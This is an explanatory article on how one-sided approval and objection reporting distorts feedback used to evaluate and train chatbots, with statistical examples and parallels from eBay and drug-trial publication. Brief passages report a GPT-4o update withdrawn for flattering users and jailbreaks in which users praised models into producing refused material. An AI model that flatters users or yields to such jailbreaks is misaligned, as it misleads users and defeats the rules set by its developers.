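# Asymmetric reporting of approval and objection in human and AI feedback

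## What feedback pipelines record and what silence can mean

Developers gather feedback on how good an AI system's outputs are from users, paid raters and other AI models. They use it to measure how well the system works and to train the next version. An output can receive an approval (a positive report, such as a thumbs-up), an objection (a negative report, such as a thumbs-down or a list of faults) or, as with most chatbot answers, silence (no report of either kind).

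Reporting is asymmetric when people who like an output and people who dislike it are not equally likely to report it. If diners call the waiter over when their soup is cold but say nothing when it is hot, a restaurant owner who relies on those reports will think the kitchen is worse than it is. If unhappy diners instead leave without complaining and never come back, the owner will think it is better than it is. AI developers have more at stake because they also train their systems on the reports. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as one of its training signals, and that the company withdrew the update within days because it flattered users.

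### From a chatbot answer to a training run

After a chatbot answers a question, the user may click thumbs up or thumbs down, rephrase the question, copy the text into an email or close the window. The click is explicit feedback, a deliberate verdict. The other actions are implicit feedback, from which someone else has to infer a verdict. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between explicit feedback, which people give consciously and a learning system can use directly, and implicit feedback, such as a facial expression, which needs interpreting first.

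Whether a user counts as silent depends on what the developer logs. If someone copies an answer and leaves without rating it, a developer who logs only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings records nothing, while one who also logs copying can count it as approval. The software company Cursor tracks behaviour such as whether its coding model Composer's edits survive in the user's code and whether the user's next message sounds dissatisfied (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). Cursor turns users' responses into training signals and can release a new version of the model about every five hours.

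In ordinary chat, most implicit feedback is in the user's next message. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had an AI model search conversations for five kinds of it. Four are objections: the user repeats or rephrases the request, points out an error and corrects it, points out an error without correcting it, or asks for clarification. The fifth is approval, such as "Great job!". Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use the same scheme and add a label for "no feedback". A request like "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as an objection because it implies that the first plot fell short. A satisfied user who moves on to the next question without comment is labeled "no feedback".

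These inferences can be wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The second message looks like a correction, but the first recipe may have been fine for anyone else who asked the same thing.

ChatGPT users can opt out of having their chats used for training, and temporary chats are excluded regardless of that setting. But according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may train on the entire conversation around it. Only the conversations that such a user rates can therefore enter the training data, and the unrated ones are missing entirely rather than recorded as having no feedback.

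*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the log is turned into labels, and the labels into a trained model, for Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. A user can long-press a message and attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest request, the answer and a label of 1 if the answer received a heart or 0 if it did not. Because hearts are rare, the team raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%.

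Han and colleagues define 0 as negative feedback but assign it to every answer without a heart. An answer that pleased a user who never leaves reactions therefore gets the same label as an answer the user hated. Answers that drew a thumbs-down, a button Meta AI also had, get that label too.

The team used these labels to train a reward model, a model that learns from feedback to score outputs. This one estimates the probability that an answer will receive a heart. Training requires scores for huge numbers of answers that no user has seen, so the reward model provides them instead. The policy is the model that produces the answers and is updated using their scores. For each prompt, Meta's policy generated four candidate answers, and the procedure used the highest-scoring one to update it. Two other reward models, trained on expert annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety. Their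 weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in different runs.

Finally, Meta ran an A/B test, giving the resulting versions to randomly chosen users and counting hearts again. Any bias in who leaves hearts therefore affects both the training and the test of whether the training worked. OpenAI also runs A/B tests, and considers thumbs ratings together with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

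### Forced comparisons and voluntary thumbs

Meta's procedure is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of fitting a language model to people's preferences. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. Developers start with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, and often train it further on examples of ideal answers. They have it write several answers to the same prompt and pay crowdworkers to compare them. They then use these comparisons to train a reward model to give the preferred answers higher scores. In the reinforcement learning step, the language model (now called the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

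Paid comparisons leave much less room for silence than thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The developer chooses which answers to compare, and the rater's job is to pick one, so raters give a verdict even when they don't feel strongly enough to click a button unprompted.

Kirk and colleagues note that most pairwise comparisons offer no option for "neither is good", which they think may be a particular problem when raters are assessing harm. If both answers are dangerous, the rater still has to choose one, and the objection to both goes unrecorded. A thumbs-down would record that objection, but only if someone pressed the button. The two methods also draw on different people. Han and colleagues wanted users' own signals because expert annotators working from guidelines may not share users' priorities.

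### From an AI critic to an empty list

Developers increasingly use AI models to check outputs. A model used as a judge gives a verdict on whether an output is acceptable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, for instance, had a judge decide, yes or no, whether a revised answer had fixed a given problem. A model used as a critic looks for faults, and its report has no built-in way to record that an output is good. If the critic finds no faults, it returns an empty list.

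Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a service that checks proposed changes to software, describes how the service produces its feedback. Several AI agents examine the change, each looking for a different class of fault. A verification step removes false alarms, and the service then merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments next to the relevant lines. If no findings remain, a status entry reports that the review detected no issues. The overall result of the check is always "neutral", even when the review crashes or runs out of time, so that a review can never block a change. The title of the status entry mentions any such error, but a program that reads only the result, or counts only comments, will treat a failed review the same as one that found no issues.

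Users of the service can also limit what it reports. They can tell it to skip generated files, to post at most five minor findings per review, or to leave out new minor findings after the first round. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that programmers stop using a noisy reviewer, so for OpenAI's own code reviewer they accepted somewhat more missed faults in return for fewer false alarms. They warn against taking a clean review as a guarantee of safety. But for the automated checks that train code-writing models, they want to catch as many mistakes as possible and put up with false alarms. An empty list from such a check is therefore better evidence of sound code than an empty list from the reviewer programmers see.

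One remedy is to ask for a verdict along with the list. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* (2025), a guide for programmers, requires the model to output a list of findings, which may be empty, and an overall verdict of either "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect". An empty list therefore comes with an explicit judgment of the patch. But later steps can still make an empty list look the same as a missing output file. The guide's sample script for GitHub posts no line-by-line comments in either case, so a programmer has to check for the separate summary comment or read the script's log to tell them apart.

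The AI reviewer also receives feedback. Anthropic attaches thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to each finding and uses the counts to tune the reviewer. A programmer can object to a false alarm with one click, but can't use the buttons to report a fault the reviewer missed, because they appear only on findings.

### What silence can mean

The same blank can come about in at least five ways, for people and for AI critics.

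| What happened | A person with a chatbot answer | An AI critic checking code |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, no report | The user gets what they needed and moves on | The code is sound and the list comes back empty |
| Dissatisfied, no report | The user gives up and tries elsewhere | The critic finds a fault of a kind that its instructions exclude |
| Never looked | The user closes the window before reading | The organisation has reached its spending cap and the review never starts |
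| Looked and missed the fault | The user believes a wrong date | The critic processes the faulty line and flags nothing |
| Report lost in processing | A filter throws the conversation out before training | The run times out, or the output file goes missing |

Evidence lost in processing is easy to overlook because no one who gave or received the answer sees the loss. Cursor's team at first discarded every example in which Composer had issued a malformed command, which also removed the evidence of those failures.

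The feedback a developer receives depends on three rates. The true approval rate, q, is the share of outputs that the people or critics would judge acceptable if all of them gave a verdict. The approval-reporting rate, a, is the chance that a satisfied person reports approval. The objection-reporting rate, b, is the chance that a dissatisfied person reports an objection. A developer who counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings sees only the combined effect of all three.

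Even a perfect measurement of q would not show how many answers are correct. A user who believes a wrong date is satisfied and would say so if asked, so their silence is good evidence of satisfaction but misleading evidence about whether the answer is correct.

The asymmetry can run in either direction, and sometimes the product's design determines which. The data that Han and colleagues built from hearts records only approval, so b is zero by construction. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes the reverse for the Playground, a web page where software developers try out models. Organisations that opt in get a thumbs-down button on the answers, and the document mentions no thumbs-up, so a is zero. Where both buttons are available, a and b depend on what people do, and the common belief that people complain when unhappy and stay quiet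 when content is a guess until somebody measures it.

### Three classes of missing data

Statisticians use a classification that goes back to Donald Rubin, which sorts missing data by what makes a value likely to be missing.

Data are missing completely at random if their absence is unrelated to any of the values, recorded or unrecorded. *Teaching Missing Data Methodology to Undergraduates Using a Group-Based Project* gives the example of a laboratory that loses a day's measurements because an assay fails. The remaining measurements are still a fair sample. Similarly, a server fault that erased one random hour of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not bias the ratings that remained.

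The second class, "missing at random", has a misleading name, because the missing data do follow a pattern, but one that other recorded facts fully explain. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) use the example of blood pressure in medical records. Doctors measure it more often in older patients and in those with heart disease, who also tend to have higher readings. In the paper's simulated data, the reading is missing for 80% of young patients without heart disease but only 10% of elderly patients with it, so the recorded average is too high for the population as a whole. But among patients of the same age and heart health, those with and without a reading have similar blood pressure, so an analyst can correct the average by adjusting for age and heart disease. For a chatbot, the counterpart would be programmers who click the thumbs buttons more than other users and are also harder to please, provided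 that satisfied and dissatisfied programmers click equally often and that the same holds within every other group.

Data are missing not at random if absence depends on the missing value itself, even among cases that look alike in every recorded respect. Bhaskaran and Smeeth give the example of body mass index, where a doctor weighs a patient who looks overweight because it seems medically relevant. If two patients match on everything else in the file, the heavier one is still more likely to have a recorded weight. Feedback is missing not at random whenever a and b differ among users who are otherwise alike in the log. Correction is then much harder, because analysts have to model the missingness itself, case by case. *Two-stage maximum likelihood approach for item-level missing data in regression* gives this as the reason studies of general methods typically cover only the two easier classes.

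According to Bhaskaran and Smeeth, a dataset alone cannot show whether its values are missing at random, because the assumption concerns values that nobody recorded. For a chatbot, those values are the opinions of users who gave no rating. More ratings from other users will not reveal those opinions, so the developer has to ask some of the silent users or use knowledge from outside the log.

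## How often people report approval and objection

The belief that people complain and otherwise keep quiet combines two claims, that most reports are objections and that dissatisfied people are more likely to report than satisfied ones. Counting reports can settle only the first claim.

In published counts of button ratings, approvals far outnumber objections, but in most studies of typed replies to chatbots, objections are more common. The online marketplace eBay is a rare case where researchers separately estimated how often satisfied and dissatisfied people report.

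### Rating buttons

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude may weaken users' judgement, drew on 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of these a thumbs-up. The monthly figure was lowest in December 2024, at 72.8%, and highest in July and October 2025, at 83.7%. Claude may have improved over that time, but the mix of rated conversations also changed, with software development making up a falling share. The paper warns that users who rate answers are self-selected and may do so mainly when an answer is notably good or bad.

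Approvals of Claude outnumber objections by about four to one. This doesn't show whether satisfied users are more likely to click a thumbs rating, because the split also depends on how many answers satisfied people. If 95% did, a dissatisfied user would have to be nearly five times as likely to click as a satisfied one to produce an 80 to 20 split, which would support the common belief that people are quicker to complain. If only 60% did, a satisfied user would have to be more than two and a half times as likely to click as a dissatisfied one.

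Users rate very few answers. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 programmers using Cider Chat, a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the programmers had about 6,300 conversations and rated about 200 of the roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. About 2% of conversations contained at least one rating. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to users' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. Hearts on Meta AI are rarer still, at about one message in a thousand.

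Students of English in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) responded slightly more often. They could like or dislike AI-written comments on the grammar of their essays, and did so for about 3% of the comments they viewed. Likes made up 92% of the ratings, and between 90% and 95% for each of the three systems that wrote the comments. But nearly half the students never opened the tab with the grammar comments, so their lack of ratings isn't evidence about quality. Of the 259 students who rated any comments, the 71 who rated more than one left about 400 of the 588 ratings. Learners also have difficulty spotting mistaken grammar comments, which may partly explain why dislikes were so rare.

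People report far more often when someone asks them to. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), researchers asked users of an AI system for analysing genetic data to submit feedback after each completed analysis. Eleven participants submitted 96 reports over 111 conversations, and each participant's ratio of reports to conversations was between 67% and 100%. The paper treats these ratios as conservative, since one analysis could take several conversations and some conversations may have been unrelated to the study. Eleven research participants don't represent the general public, but the gap between 67% and 0.6% is large enough to suggest that chatbot users often give no feedback because nobody asks them to.

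### What users type next

Nam and colleagues also had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, label the tone of every message the Google programmers typed except the first in each conversation. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive, and nearly all the rest were neutral or opened a conversation. Two of the researchers checked 50 messages of each kind by hand and agreed with 85% of the negative labels and 69% of the positive ones, and errors of that size can't explain a ratio of seven to one.

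The researchers' explanation is that programmers have to say what is wrong with code to get it improved, but can use code that meets their needs without commenting on it.

Liu and colleagues found objections to be even more common in two public collections of chat logs. WildChat comes from a free service that gave people access to GPT models in exchange for their conversation logs. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people go to compare chatbots. The researchers read 108 conversations and marked every user message after the first as approval, objection or no feedback. Here is how many of those messages contained feedback of either kind:

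| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Approval was rare, and objections were frequent in the later messages, but this does not mean that nine out of ten WildChat users were unhappy. Every conversation in the sample had at least two user messages, so the sample excluded people who asked one question, got a good answer and left. The table mostly reflects people who kept writing because they still wanted something. The LMSYS sample was skewed further because it came from a set of conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already labelled for feedback.

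*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that approval made up 1.25% of user messages in its logs. It gives the same reason for the shortage of praise, that satisfied users often just end the conversation. In the Google data, conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. Frustrated users therefore contribute more messages and get more weight in any count by message.

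Liu and colleagues found that most user objections were to inadequate chatbot answers rather than to refusals. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers, whether users had objected, approved or done neither.

In both collections, however, the requests that led to approval were slightly more toxic than average. Many of the praised LMSYS exchanges were jailbreaks, in which users used praise to encourage a model to produce material it is supposed to refuse. A developer who trains on those messages as approval will reward the model for breaking its rules.

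Replies to ChatGPT are an exception to the mostly negative pattern. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automated system to classify a representative sample of conversations. By mid-2025, positive follow-ups were more than four times as common as negative ones, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The ratio reached seven to one for conversations about self-expression and was lowest for multimedia and technical help. The lower ratio for technical help probably explains part of the difference from Google, where everyone was using a coding tool. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, according to co-author David Deming's blog, forklightning.

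The four-to-one ratio deserves less trust than the thumbs data, though. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* points out that human annotators in the study's validation exercise barely agreed with each other about which interactions had gone well. Their kappa was 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Liu's annotators reached 0.74 when they sorted messages into approval, objection and no feedback. The ChatGPT classifier did match users' direct feedback in at least one respect. Requests for information or advice scored higher than other messages on both the classifier and direct feedback, according to a passage from the study quoted in Doug Belshaw's *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*.

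### Training on typed objections

Because objections are common in chat logs, Liu and colleagues tried to use them to improve two small language models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench. GPT-4 graded the answers.

The first experiments used KTO, a training method that makes a model more likely to produce answers like those users praised and less likely to produce answers like those they criticised. Mistral improved, in some cases a great deal. Vicuna's MT-Bench score hardly changed, and its WildBench score fell, dropping from 26.0 to 21.3 when it was trained on the LMSYS logs.

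The researchers then tried to use the content of the objections. They asked a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to rewrite the criticised answers, either with the user's complaint included or from the original request alone, and trained the small models on the rewrites. Including the complaint raised the MT-Bench score in three of four comparisons but lowered the WildBench score in all four, including a drop from 51.7 to 31.8 for Mistral trained on WildChat.

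Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. Selecting conversations with objections also didn't reliably help. When the stronger model answered from scratch, training on randomly chosen conversations gave slightly or clearly better WildBench scores than training on those with objections.

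### What silence revealed on eBay

None of the chatbot studies can separate how satisfied people were from how readily they reported it. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) found a way to separate the two on eBay, using records of 51,062 rare-coin auctions from 2002. Buyers and sellers could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. Buyers left a rating in 68% of trades and sellers in 77%, and about 99% of each side's ratings were positive.

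Dellarocas and Wood assumed that each trader had a good, mediocre or bad experience and either reported it honestly, as positive, neutral or negative, or stayed silent. The buyer and seller each had four possible actions, so every trade falls into one of 16 combinations, and eBay's records show how common each one was. They used these records to estimate the probabilities of the nine possible pairs of experiences, along with six reporting rates, one for each kind of experience for buyers and for sellers. They looked for the values that made the recorded combinations most likely.

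Buyers left no rating in 32% of trades and sellers left none in 23%. If these were independent, neither partner would have left a rating in about 7% of trades, but the actual figure was 11.8%. In the simplest version of the model, traders don't react to each other's ratings, so the only explanation for the excess is that some trades disappointed both partners and neither reported it.

Traders on eBay did react to each other, however, because each could see the other's rating as soon as it appeared. Dellarocas and Wood therefore built a second version that also used the order and timing of the ratings. It gave these estimates, in which the reporting rates apply to traders whose partner has not yet left a rating:

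| Experience | Share of buyers | Buyers who report it | Share of sellers | Sellers who report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 67.7% | 85.7% | 81.9% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 2.6% | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 78.6% | 0.6% | 87.2% |

A fifth of buyers were mildly disappointed, and almost none of them reported it. The very dissatisfied buyers did speak up, and people who expect unhappy customers to complain are probably thinking of them, but they were too few to change the total much. For the two groups combined, the objection-reporting rate, b, was about 5%, compared with an approval-reporting rate, a, of 68%.

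The comparison between very dissatisfied and satisfied buyers is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the reporting rate of very dissatisfied buyers runs from 51.5% to 97%, and the simpler model put that rate at 41%, half that of satisfied buyers. In both models, mildly dissatisfied buyers almost never report.

The satisfaction estimates depend on the model's assumptions. If both partners stayed silent about a trade for some other shared reason, such as the coin being too cheap to bother rating, the model could count their silence as mild disappointment. It would also count a mildly disappointed buyer as satisfied if that buyer left a positive rating to be nice. Still, an estimate of about 80% satisfied buyers is easier to believe than 99%, especially since internet auctions made up 16% of the consumer fraud complaints that the US Federal Trade Commission received in 2004.

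Ratings on shopping sites also tend to be either very high or very low. The business researchers Nan Hu, Paul Pavlou and Jie Zhang described the usual pattern on Amazon as J-shaped, with many five-star ratings, a smaller peak at one star and few ratings in between. They suggested that buyers are a favourable sample because people mostly buy things they expect to like. They also suggested that people with strong feelings about a product are more likely to review it than people who found it all right. When the researchers had everyone in a group rate the same product, the ratings formed a single peak instead.

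Chatbot users may also be a favourable sample, since people who dislike a chatbot can stop using it. At Google, programmers who stopped using Cider Chat tended to have written more negative messages in the preceding weeks than those who continued, though the correlation was weak (0.15).

### Why people report or stay silent

People report both approval and objection less often when reporting takes effort. This produces an asymmetry only if one group has a better reason to make the effort, and people who object often do so because they hope to get a fix. A user who types that an answer is wrong may get a better one within seconds, whereas a thumbs-down goes to the developer and leaves the user with the same bad answer. This could be why buttons collect mostly approval while typed replies often contain objections, although the figures come from different products and nobody has isolated the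 cause.

eBay traders seem to have followed a similar logic. They posted neutral and negative ratings later than positive ones, and Dellarocas and Wood think this is because partners usually tried to settle a problem between themselves before giving up and rating each other. The public objection came last, so any dispute that they settled privately might leave no trace.

People who are happy overall also object when they want something improved. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) reports that 22% of survey respondents who left a negative comment about a software application still said they were satisfied with it. In another survey, about a tutorial, 46% of those who left a negative comment gave the tutorial a score above 9.

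The eBay estimates suggest that anger raises the objection rate mainly among people with a serious grievance. Other people's complaints may add to this anger, since very dissatisfied eBay buyers were much more likely to leave a negative rating if the seller already had some.

Fear of retaliation makes angry people less likely to report. An eBay seller could rate a buyer only once, so a seller who had already left a positive rating could not retaliate with a negative one. Dellarocas and Wood estimated that very dissatisfied buyers who had not yet reported were about two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment after receiving a positive rating as before it.

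After receiving a positive rating, a satisfied buyer or seller also became more than three times as likely to post one at any given moment. Mildly dissatisfied buyers became about a third as likely to post a neutral rating, and mildly dissatisfied sellers about a seventh as likely. Returning favours in this way raises a and lowers b. Dellarocas and Wood also cite psychological research finding that people are reluctant to pass on bad news, even when they have no favour to repay.

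A chatbot doesn't rate its users, so neither retaliation nor returned favours can explain why people give Claude four times as many thumbs-up as thumbs-down. Some politeness may carry over from how people treat each other. Nam and colleagues based their study on an older theory that people apply social norms to computers without thinking, and a few programmers thanked Cider Chat warmly for fixing a bug. But only 1% of Cider Chat turns were positive in tone, so politeness doesn't seem to produce much approval there.

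Users may also not object because they haven't noticed a fault. In *Who's in Charge?*, conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs with Claude's help received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The share was well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own values, often with signs of regret. Unnoticed faults therefore raise q, the true approval rate, without changing a or b.

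| Setting | Which report is more common | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, thumbs buttons | Approval, about 4 to 1 | Unclear: many satisfied users, or dissatisfied ones who don't click |
| AI comments on student essays, like and dislike buttons | Approval, about 12 to 1 | Learners may not notice mistakes |
| Google's coding assistant, typed replies | Objection, about 7 to 1 | An objection can lead to better code |
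| WildChat and LMSYS, typed replies | Objection | Satisfied users leave without replying |
| ChatGPT, typed replies | Approval, more than 4 to 1 | Little programming, and a loosely defined measure of satisfaction |
| eBay, ratings by buyers and sellers | Approval, about 99% | Mildly dissatisfied traders stay silent; favours and fear of retaliation |
| Amazon, star ratings | Approval, with a smaller peak at one star | Buyers expect to like what they buy, and strong feelings prompt reviews |

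## How one-sided reporting distorts a measured approval rate

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 9,000 of them satisfy the user, so the true approval rate, q, is 0.90. Satisfied users click thumbs up 1% of the time (a = 0.01), and dissatisfied users click thumbs down 5% of the time (b = 0.05). The developer receives 90 approvals and 50 objections. Approvals make up 64% of the reports, even though 90% of the answers satisfied the user.

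In general, reported approvals are a share qa of all outputs and reported objections are a share (1 − q)b, so:

observed share of approvals = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

The formula assumes that people report honestly, so nobody who disliked an answer clicks thumbs up. If a and b are equal, they cancel out and the observed share equals q. The bias therefore comes from the difference between the two rates, not from a low response rate by itself.

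The size of the bias is easier to see in odds. The chatbot has nine satisfied users for every dissatisfied one, but satisfied users are only a fifth as likely to report. The developer therefore sees 9 × 1/5 = 1.8 approvals per objection, or a 64% approval rate. The observed odds are always the true odds multiplied by a/b, which is one fifth here.

On eBay, one-sided reporting instead inflates the measured approval rate. Dellarocas and Wood estimated that 79% of buyers were satisfied, and that satisfied buyers reported their experience 68% of the time (a), compared with about 5% for dissatisfied buyers (b). These estimates give an observed approval share of 98%, close to the 99% of ratings that were positive.

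### When the worse model gets the higher score

Now suppose a second chatbot satisfies only 80% of its users, but a is 0.02 and b is 0.03. Out of 10,000 answers, it receives 160 approvals and 60 objections, so 73% of its feedback is approval. A developer who picks the chatbot with the higher share of approvals will pick the worse one.

The ranking reverses like this only if a/b differs between the models by a larger factor than the true odds do, and in the opposite direction. The first chatbot's true odds are 9 to 1 and the second's are 4 to 1, so the first's are 2.25 times as high. But a/b is one fifth for the first and two thirds for the second, so the second's a/b is about 3.3 times as high.

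Random assignment in an A/B test doesn't rule out this distortion. Both versions get similar users, but one version may still make its users more likely to give feedback. For example, a chatbot with a warmer tone might prompt more of its satisfied users to click thumbs up without satisfying more users overall.

If a/b is the same for both models, the better one always gets the higher share, but the gap between their shares can still be misleading. If a/b is one fifth, true rates of 90% and 80% appear as 64% and 44%, which doubles the gap from 10 points to 20. With the eBay rates, the same true rates appear as 99% and 98%, and a developer could easily dismiss the difference as noise.

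### When silence carries information

In the first example, 9,860 of the 10,000 answers get no report. Of these, 8,910 satisfied the user and 950 didn't, so 90.4% of the silent users were satisfied. The general formula is:

chance that a silent user was satisfied = q(1 − a) / (q(1 − a) + (1 − q)(1 − b))

A developer who already knew that q was 90% would learn almost nothing from a user's silence. Dissatisfied users are five times as likely to report as satisfied ones, but 95% of them stay silent, compared with 99% of satisfied users.

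Silence would be much more informative if a were 0.05 and b were 0.90. Then 8,550 satisfied users and 100 dissatisfied ones would be silent, and the chance that a silent user was satisfied would rise to 98.8%.

The ratio of the two silence rates, (1 − a)/(1 − b), determines how strongly silence indicates satisfaction. It is close to 1 whenever both groups rarely report, even if one group reports several times as often as the other. Silence is strong evidence of satisfaction only if nearly all dissatisfied people report. It is evidence of dissatisfaction if satisfied people usually report and dissatisfied people usually don't.

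eBay is an example of the latter. If Dellarocas and Wood's rates applied to every buyer, only 56% of silent buyers would be satisfied, compared with 79% of all buyers. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2022), in *When and Why Do Buyers Rate in Online Markets?*, describe an experiment in which the economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis put this to use. They scored sellers by positive ratings as a share of all transactions, so that unrated sales counted against a seller, and added the score to eBay's search ranking. The share of buyers who came back to the site rose from 61.55% to 61.85%. The small effect suggests that silence on eBay is a negative signal but a noisy one.

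### Why counting reports cannot settle the matter

A developer who logs every answer knows two numbers: the share of answers that drew an approval, qa, and the share that drew an objection, (1 − q)b. Two numbers can't determine three unknowns. Each row of this table gives 90 approvals and 50 objections per 10,000 answers:

| True approval rate (q) | Approval-reporting rate (a) | Objection-reporting rate (b) |
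|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 1% |
| 20% | 4.5% | 0.625% |

With more answers, all three rows would still fit.

Without assumptions about the silent users, the developer can only calculate the lowest and highest possible values of q. In this example, 1.4% of users report, 0.9% with an approval and 0.5% with an objection. So q could be anywhere from 0.9%, if every silent user was dissatisfied, to 99.5%, if every silent user was satisfied. This range is 98.6 percentage points wide, which equals the share of users who did not report.

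Assumptions about a and b narrow the range. If dissatisfied users are at least as likely to report as satisfied ones, as is commonly believed, q must be at least 64%. If they are also no more than five times as likely, q can be at most 90%. These limits are only as reliable as the assumptions, which can't be tested using the counts.

### Antidepressant trials: a complete record to compare with

Medical research is one of the few fields where researchers can compare one-sided reports with a complete record. Drug companies in the United States have to register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the trials they plan to use in an application for approval, along with the outcome they will measure. They must later give the FDA the results on that outcome, whether or not a journal publishes them.

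Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article on each one. This is what they found:

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgment | Not published |
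|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Someone who read only the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them apparently positive, a success rate of 94%. The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive.

If a positive trial counts as an approval, q is 51%, a is 97% (37 of 38) and b is 8% (3 of 36). The formula then gives an observed share of 92.5%. The share in the journals was slightly higher because 11 objections were reported as approvals. In those trials, the outcome the company had named in advance showed no significant effect. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a positive result on another outcome.

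Articles like these also make the worst-case calculation wrong. A reader who knew that there were 74 trials and believed every article would conclude that at least 48 had succeeded, a success rate of at least 65%. That minimum is well above the true rate because the calculation assumes that the reports are honest.

On the other hand, anyone who knew that a trial had taken place but couldn't find it in a journal could be fairly sure that it hadn't gone well, because 22 of the 23 unpublished trials were negative or questionable. But journal readers usually had no list of trials, so they couldn't tell that any were missing.

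The missing results also made the drugs look more effective. The average effect was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals, about a third higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's complete data. The drugs still beat the placebo in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held the results back or journals had rejected them.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise for four newer drugs and found a smaller bias. By its count, journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones, or 47%, compared with 11% of negative trials for the older drugs. At those newer reporting rates, the formula still turns a true success rate of 50% into an apparent 68%. New rules on registering trials and publishing their results had come into force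 in the meantime and may explain the improvement, though the study covers only 30 trials and wasn't designed to test that.

### Side-effect reports: objections without a denominator

Once a drug is on sale, the FDA collects reports of suspected side effects from patients, doctors and manufacturers. Nobody sends in a report to say that a pill caused no trouble, so a is zero. The database also doesn't record how many people took the drug. If N people take it and a share 1 − q of them have a reaction, the number of reports is N(1 − q)b, where N, q and b are all unknown. When reports double, the drug may have twice as many users, it may harm twice the share of them, or the people it harms may have become twice as likely to report.

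The FDA warns on the page for its Adverse Event Monitoring System, which replaced several older databases in 2026, that the reports can't be used to estimate how often a side effect occurs. A disclaimer quoted in *FDA Launching Unified Adverse Event Monitoring System*, an article by the law firm Reed Smith, attributes this to under-reporting and a lack of information about use. It also says the data alone can't show whether one product has a higher rate than another or whether a rate has changed over time. A developer who compares raw counts of thumbs-down clicks for two chatbots, or for the same chatbot in two different months, has the same problem.

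Publicity can greatly increase the number of reports. In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports of adverse reactions that followed. These rose from about 6 a month before any media coverage to about 79 a month in the four months when television news ran stories about patients who blamed the new drug for their symptoms. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the stories mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24.

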